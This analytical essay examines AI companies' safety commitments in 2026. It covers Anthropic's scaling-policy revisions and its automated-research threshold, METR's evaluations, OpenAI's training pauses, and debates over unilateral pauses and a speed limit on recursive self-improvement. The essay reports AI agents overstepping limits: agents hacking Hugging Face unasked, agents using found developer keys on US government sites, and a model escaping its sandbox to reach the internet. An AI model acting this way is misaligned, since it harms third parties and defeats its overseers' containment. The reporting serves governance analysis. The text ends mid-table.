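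Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explained how the company had dealt with those risks.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6's predecessor.

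Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold. The remaining threshold was the ability to "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". As GovAI points out, Anthropic had already defined the higher threshold this way in practice. Version 3.0 also changed the affirmative case from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, and removed the company's pause commitment.

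The timing looks bad. A company admitted that it could barely rule out a threshold, and within a fortnight the threshold was gone.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that burdensome consequences create an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. This is a serious argument about pauses and about security against governments, both of which could take years. It is less convincing about the affirmative case, because Anthropic had just written a similar document, the sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

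A better defence is that the lower threshold measured the wrong thing. An AI system that does a junior researcher's job is not obviously dangerous, whereas one that doubles the pace of progress might produce new dangers faster than anyone can test for them. But Anthropic could have accepted this and still declared the lower threshold crossed, given outsiders the written case it had promised, and then replaced the rule for later models. Outsiders would then have had no reason to wonder about the date.

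### Doubling what?

Readers soon noticed that the new wording was ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities grow twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, specified that it meant capabilities. Anthropic regarded this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

The chosen reading is the more natural one, but it is also far harder to meet. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, estimated the gap with a simple model. Her reasoning, which appears in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

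1. Capabilities grow because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If the two contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally too, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers' output therefore has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
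3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the output has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Her guess for late 2026 is about ten times.

On the same assumptions, a company whose researchers became twice as productive would find better methods about 1.4 times as fast, and its models' capabilities would grow only about 20% faster. The company would have crossed the threshold under the reading that Anthropic rejected, but would not be close under the one Anthropic chose. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up from internal models at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, although people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them.

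So for at least five weeks, from late February until April, two readers of the policy could have reached severalfold different estimates of how much help from AI would trigger it. The revision fixed that, but the chosen quantity was still not easy to measure.

### Is 1.97 less than two?

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the July 2026 version of the policy has two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress that the company observes or expects. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration.

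The replacement test is fairly clear, and no model seems close to passing it. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but METR was uncertain.

The doubling test is much harder to apply, because it needs a baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much, and with the progress it would now expect without AI's help. Nobody can observe the second baseline, so estimating it means guessing what several thousand people would have achieved with worse tools.

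Progress also has to be measured, and Anthropic does this with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The measured trend depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the trend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same.) The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up also changed quickly. They were 1.5 or more in late September, then about 1.7, and including newer internal models raised the figure to about 1.9 by early November.

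METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

The August report shows that a small difference can matter a lot. Its public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

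METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, two years of ordinary progress would take one year and about six days, just short of the company's threshold of two years of progress in one. Both versions were accurate, but a reader of the public one would not have guessed that the company was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

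METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It described the models as plausibly having crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

A second METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more internal data. Its central estimate was that capabilities were growing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which means two years of progress at the earlier pace would take between eight and eighteen months. A threshold of two is well within that range, so even evaluators with unusual access could not say with confidence whether Anthropic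 had crossed it.

Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen its secret parts, read the published version and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public cannot check her conclusion or METR's, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason to withhold it if faster progress is the danger.

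### Met on the basis of models that do not exist yet

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It therefore had to file a prospectus, which tells investors about a company and its risks. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on automated research. Together with the company's safety documents, they give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
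|---|---|---|
| July | Assessment of Claude Opus 5 | The model does not cross the threshold |
| August | Risk Report, public version | AI has sped up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The risk is low, and the model is well below human researchers |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
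| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic has in the past failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Zinner is right that the last two entries can both be true, although they look contradictory. The card covers one model, while the amendment bases the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything Anthropic had observed in current models. The policy allows Anthropic to count such expectations.

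A good reason to allow a trigger based on expectations is that it can take effect before test scores establish the acceleration. The prospectus describes much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators". A test score shows that a new model is better only after the research that improved it has finished. If the company waited for a clear trend in the scores, it would be deciding how to supervise work that its staff and models had already done.

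But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. The amendment did not specify which future models Anthropic expected to accelerate progress, by how much, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the topics it could not discuss because of the redactions. A different company with the same rule could go years without expecting such acceleration, and nobody outside the company could show that it was wrong.

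Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts most of Anthropic's recent threshold decisions but rejects the one in the system card, because METR had published its estimate of roughly double speed only days earlier. He also thinks all such decisions come down to "vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then decides without having stated what number would have changed its mind. This criticism seems a little unfair, since the rule does contain a number, but it fairly describes how Anthropic applied the rule. The number was two, the estimate was 1.9, and the company reached opposite verdicts in two documents a day apart by asking slightly different questions.

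The determination appeared in a prospectus, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The type of document may also matter, because American investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company a strong reason to keep correcting the passage.

### What did the policy require?

By November 2026, very little of what the policy attached to this threshold was both new and binding. As GovAI explains, Anthropic commits at this point to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, none of which is binding. Zinner lists the main ones:

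- Anthropic is to record all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or by AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything".
- It is to carry out ambitious research on security.
- It is to assess systematically whether its models pursue the goals it intended, both by studying their inner workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
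- It is to get better at finding ways around its own filters than the outsiders who compete for rewards.

Anthropic met the last goal five weeks before declaring that it had reached the threshold. Achieving the first would be valuable because, according to the prospectus, parts of the work may become hard for any person to understand or control as AI does more of it. But a company can pursue such a goal for a long time without reaching it. None of the four goals involves slowing the research, although Anthropic had made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

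Stronger measures, including the strong argument that replaced the affirmative case, appear only in the recommendations for the whole industry. Under the 2025 wording, the company would have had to give the public an affirmative case by now at the latest, because the threshold for dramatic acceleration is higher than the one for replacing a junior researcher.

It is also unclear whether the determination triggers an outside review, because that requirement applies only to models above the threshold, and Anthropic maintains that no current model is. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request a review of the August report. METR's two studies went further than most official reviews would, but they depended on Anthropic agreeing to give METR access.

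Anthropic wrote in the amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. This is odd because three years earlier the company had begun writing rules meant to settle such implications in advance.

However, this case partly supports the company's argument about incentives. The company had predicted that thresholds with lighter consequences would be easier to declare honestly, and it did declare this one, on evidence it could have called inconclusive. The August report suggests that some incentive to be less than candid remained, since the public version was more reassuring than the private one. The declaration was useful because legislators, investors and rival developers now know that one leading company expects AI to double the pace of its progress, but the threshold did much less to change what the company does.

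### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did stop training in 2026, twice, and no capability threshold seems to have been the reason.

The first pause followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI on Hugging Face, a start-up. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was suspending some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. An Associated Press article, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), dates the pause to July and also links it to the disclosure of the attack. The plan to rewrite the rules suggests that the existing ones may not have called for the pause.

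More is known about the second pause, which followed the incident of 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI explained in a report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The incident proved this assumption false, so OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

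Stopping the one run came close to following a written trigger, because the company had recorded an assumption that safety depended on and acted when it failed, though people took hours to stop the run. The wider pause, by contrast, was a choice by managers. On 25 September, hours before the pause became public, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked.

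The Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development at the Critical level cannot explain the pause, because OpenAI was still training frontier models almost three weeks after it announced its first Critical model. The framework's triggers depend on a model's capabilities, but the problem in September was with the containment around a model, which can fail at any capability level.

Before restarting training, OpenAI planned to complete two specific tasks, confirming that it had closed the gap and then having testers attack the system again. It also told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

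OpenAI halted its most important work for days without an applicable written trigger, while Anthropic reached a trigger it had spent years refining and carried on. This is awkward for advocates of written triggers. But OpenAI was responding to visible incidents, and no threshold for automated research is visible in the same way. OpenAI could tell that a model had reached the internet without having to estimate whether a factor was 1.97 or 2.

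But a rule that depends on incidents only works for dangers that give a small warning first, and only if someone notices. It also leaves the response to whoever is in charge at the time. Different managers might have fixed the fault, restarted the one run and kept the others going, without breaking any published commitment.

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. In October it turned part of its improvised response into a standing rule that bans internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The automatic stop it described in November applies to a job that breaks this rule. Managers still have to decide whether to stop all the other jobs as well, as OpenAI did in September.

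## Should a developer's commitment depend on what its rivals do?

OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company slowed its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But both pauses lasted about two weeks or less. A pause commitment might require a company to stop for years, and in that time a less careful competitor could build the dangerous model instead.

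### Does a lone pause reduce the risk?

Suppose two developers are close to building a dangerous model, and one is more careful than the other. The table gives invented numbers for the chance that either causes a catastrophe.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer pauses | 5% | 15% or 25% |
| Careful developer continues | 12% | 20% |

The risk is much lower if both developers pause than if neither does, but neither can bring about a joint pause alone. This is a collective action problem, and how the careful developer should respond depends on what happens if only it pauses. The risk might fall to 15%, because there is one fewer dangerous model and the rival feels less pressure to cut corners. In that case the careful developer makes everyone safer by pausing, whatever its rival does. Or the risk might rise to 25%, because the less careful rival now builds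 the most powerful model first.

A pause might also persuade the rival to stop. Suppose the rival continues if the careful developer does, but if the careful developer pauses, the rival also pauses with probability *r*. On the pessimistic figure, pausing leaves a risk of 5*r* + 25(1 − *r*) per cent, which is below 20 per cent only if *r* is greater than 1/4.

Anthropic's current policy assumes something like the pessimistic figure. In version 3.0, Anthropic warned that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the warning in June 2026 while calling for a way to slow or pause development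 if AI systems start improving themselves faster than society can manage.

Nobody has measured which figure is more accurate. The answer probably depends on how close the rival is and how long the pause lasts, since a two-year pause would almost certainly change who leads and an eleven-day pause hardly would.

### From an emergency clause to no pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's policy made almost no allowance for competition. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Under a footnote, Anthropic could relax a model's safeguards if the world's defences improved, but not because competitors' models were equally dangerous, since that would invite a "race to the bottom".

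The exception was for an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help to stop it. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, described this as a "narrow case".

Anthropic still called the second version, from October 2024, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to an existing danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put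 significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. An ordinary competitor in a hurry could meet this condition, whereas the first version's example required a clearly bad actor.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did, such as keeping its existing protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those past the threshold for automated research:

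- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.

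Anthropic's remaining promise is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4.

GovAI points out that Anthropic's starting position has changed. Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting position matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing.

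| Version | What Anthropic does by default if safeguards are not ready | What about rivals would change this | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pauses | An extreme emergency | It pauses |
| 2.0 (2024) | Pauses | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | It pauses |
| 3.0 (2026) | May continue, and reports the risk | A clear lead, or strong safety arguments from all relevant rivals | It may continue |

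Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment", so the default will decide many cases. Neither promise to delay covers the most obvious danger, a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

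Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels. These reasons reinforce each other. Anthropic had hoped that when models reached the higher thresholds, the evidence would persuade governments to coordinate. Instead, the results were ambiguous, and the studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

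The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because outsiders might not have noticed the loose definitions for years.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing, within two years, thresholds that called for protection against governments. That was too soon to build the protection without a long pause. He thinks a lone pause on inconclusive evidence would mostly look like "crying wolf", although he can imagine a future where it would be the best way to raise the alarm. The prospect of such a pause also gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

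That incentive is a defect, but making the promise depend on rivals does not remove it. GovAI notes that a company that wants to use an exception like the one in version 2.0 has a reason to understate how much it adds to the total risk. The incentive then affects a different judgement, which the same company also makes.

The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He may mean that some developers would continue even if all the others stopped. If so, "both pause" is not a possible outcome, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would rarely apply.

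### GovAI's verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were "rather negative" about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic will not have the same effect by publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable while justifying the release.

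They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they considered the old promise conditional because it had an exception.

Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else, as it did with its Risk Reports and safety roadmap. They prefer the third option because it is honest.

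Honesty is a good reason for a company to withdraw a promise it does not intend to keep. But the comparison leaves out smaller promises, such as a pause of fixed length. Elsewhere Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments, including a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could make both however fast its competitors moved, so the collective action problem does not explain why it has not made them.

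### Was it ever a commitment?

Other critics focused more on the old promise than on the new policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their arguments, along with replies from Anthropic's staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, could recall hardly any case of a company promising an expensive safety measure for later and keeping its word "as soon as the bill comes due".

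Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but its staff had given a different impression. When a critic complained that the first version was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

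Drake Thomas, another employee, accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that many staff, himself included, had presented the promises as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also disclosed that staff had been able to see early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Outsiders therefore kept relying on the pause commitment for about a year after people inside the company began considering a replacement, and Anthropic published two revisions in that time without warning them.

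The claim that the policy was never a commitment is still slightly overstated. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's researchers prioritized its filters against weapons requests largely because the policy created pressure to have them, and many departments had to cooperate to make them work. The policy had some value, since it changed what the company did for two years. But the filters were manageable, and critics had valued the policy mainly for its promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before keeping it had required any sacrifice.

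Habryka thought the company was right to abandon the policy, because it was "obviously unworkable", but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. These positions are consistent. A builder who promises a house in a week should take longer if the house would otherwise be unsafe, but the customer may reasonably trust the builder's next promise less.

Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that he had more hope of a company taking a particular stand now than keeping a promise to take one later. Events since then support him. OpenAI stopped training twice without having promised to. Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, in which he explained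 that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well it pursues the goals people intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Stop unilaterally, or save the lead?

The disagreement about pausing alone became a public dispute in autumn 2026. On 31 October Alexander (2026), the blogger who had defended vague statements of intent, published *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes its supporters as believing that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that worried employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others race ahead. He objects that they have no plan for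 what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, ideally for decades. Plan C applies if nobody achieves one. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment stay ahead of the others and pause together shortly before they reach superintelligence. They then "burn the lead" by doing alignment research for the weeks or months until the others catch up, and at the last moment they release a model they hope is safe. He wants them to pause that late because very advanced AI systems could help with the research. A company that stops today would have no lead to use. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous, but he cannot think of a better plan for that situation.

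In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that safety measures are expensive. He says a company can afford them only if it has market power and a lead over at least the trailing firms. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks.

Plan C resembles an if-then commitment with most of the details missing. The companies would have to recognise that superintelligence is close, know how far behind their competitors are, and agree on both. Alexander mentions leads of two or six months as examples. According to Amodei, American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the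 Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If he is right, companies could carry out Plan C perfectly and still run out of time.

Mowshowitz (2026) replied to Alexander two days later in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He puts the burden of proof on the companies, writing that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But he expects, though he is not certain, that moderate forms of stopping and speaking out would on balance help Plan C too. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since both support campaigning for a global pause.

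Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it, an idea he credits to Alexander's earlier essays. He thinks Plan C has the same content as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because under both, people who are sure of their own goodness should go faster. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he had repeatedly named a mutual pause that includes governments as his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies as his second. He also accepted that the companies might fail to arrange their pause.

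Plan C does badly on Buterin's test because most developers probably consider themselves the careful ones, and if they all followed the plan, they would all race. But the test does not show that pausing alone is wise. "Always stop" is an excellent rule if everyone follows it, but the dispute is about what to do when somebody doesn't. "Stop if the others stop" also has a weakness under the test, since companies that all followed it could wait for each other forever.

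### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) offers a rule that avoids this deadlock. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves its researchers to alignment or product improvement, so it does not have to dismiss them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes. Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weaker version, in which the company stops for good and hopes for the best.

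If every developer followed Irving's rule, all of them would stop. The rule also limits the harm if a rival ignores it. In the two-developer example, an indefinite lone pause was worth trying only if the rival had more than a one-in-four chance of following. Suppose that a short pause that fails raises the risk from 20% to 21%, instead of 25%. The pause is then worthwhile if 5*r* + 21(1 − *r*) is less than 20, which is true when the rival's chance of following is more than one in sixteen. The exact figures mean little, but being able to end a pause that fails makes it worth trying even when the rival is much less likely to follow.

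Lifland proposes the same order of events for countries. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China.

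Irving also disputes that companies will agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an ordinary one. To keep a promise to stop if rivals stop, managers have to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing and how they would respond, and he does not think companies tend to do that.

The record so far mostly supports him. In its appendix, Anthropic expects the evidence about competitors to be poor. No publicly known pause began because a rival had met a condition. OpenAI stopped because of incidents in its own systems, and Anthropic delayed its next model to meet a standard it had set itself. Companies do sometimes act on unclear evidence, as Anthropic did when it added filters to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model was dangerous. But that evidence concerned its own model, and the filters were a small burden. A long pause that depends on a competitor's secret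 plans would rest on evidence that is harder to get and would be a greater burden.

The same difficulty returns at the end of Irving's pause, when the company must decide whether its rivals have followed. A rival may stop its largest training run but continue smaller experiments. Irving's order of events is still better, because the company has already stopped while it considers the evidence. But its losses grow every week, so it will be tempted to conclude that nobody followed. A stated end date, with a public test for extending the pause, would reduce that temptation.

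### What would make a conditional promise credible?

Competitors will rely on a conditional promise only if they can tell when the condition is met. "Clear evidence" that no other company will soon have a highly capable model is a poor condition, because developers keep their newest models to themselves. Announcements and large data centres are easier to observe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, considers research on better methods much harder to monitor than access to computing power. He adds that as methods improve, any computing power outside an agreement can produce more capable models, so the agreement may weaken over time.

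In a hypothetical agreement, three named companies stop frontier training for 90 days, starting one week after all three have signed. One auditor visits each company every two weeks and reports only whether training has stopped. If the auditor cannot confirm that one company has stopped, the others may resume two days later. Everyone who reads the report would agree on what the promise requires, and no company would have to show its research to a competitor. The agreement would not cover small experiments or developers that did not sign, so it might be inadequate even though it is specific.

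At present, the companies mostly report on themselves. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet arrange broader outside reviews of its reports because no well-established organisations exist to carry them out. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for instance by promising to work with them. Verified disclosure of each company's computing power would make another part of the condition observable.

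Breaking a commitment also has to carry a penalty. For voluntary policies, the main penalty is public anger, which Mowshowitz calls the enforcement mechanism, and it falls only on companies that have promised something. A commenter on his post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. If the public does react that way, a company can best avoid punishment by promising nothing.

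METR originally attached a deterrent to the exception. A developer that went ahead because of its rivals was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, which few managers would say lightly. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was based on an overestimate of how clear the evidence of danger would be, and he would tone it down.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing its policy first. Anthropic's rules allow a new version of its policy to take effect the day it is published. If changes that loosened a promise took effect only six months after publication, the old promise would still bind the company during the emergency that tempted it to change, and competitors would have time to respond. But the delay would also keep a harmful promise in force, so it suits narrow promises, such as a 90-day pause, better than an open-ended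 duty to stop.

Legislators could remove the need for such arrangements within one country by imposing the same requirement on every developer. GovAI's researchers argue that Anthropic should push harder for this if it believes its own account of the problem. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but less so about domestic ones. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The United States has a lead of six to twelve months at most, so it could pause for about that long before its government faced the choice that its companies face now.

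## Can a call to slow AI development be given a number?

If Congress wanted every American developer to slow down, it would have to decide by how much, and people who ask for a slowdown have seldom suggested a figure. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, took pacing to mean controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability, so a policy based on that definition would still need a level and a date.

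The policy writer Anton Leicht saw the appeal of pacing, which lets a government choose the speed of AI development instead of halting it and restarting later from a worse position. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published on 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some numbers for it.

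### From "slow the pace" to 14 days

Amodei had begun with an appeal much like the open letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

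He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were worth studying. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they spent that time on alignment.

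The essay made one firm promise, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. A laboratory head who agreed with all this would have known to let the evaluators in, but not whether to start her next big training run in November or January, especially as Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

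Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Only the speed limit includes a number. He treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this.

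Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic itself promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days rather than the 60. It also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

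### What does the 14-day rule require?

| Question | Answer for Anthropic's 14-day rule |
|---|---|
| Harm | AI models improve their successors so fast that people lose control of the process. |
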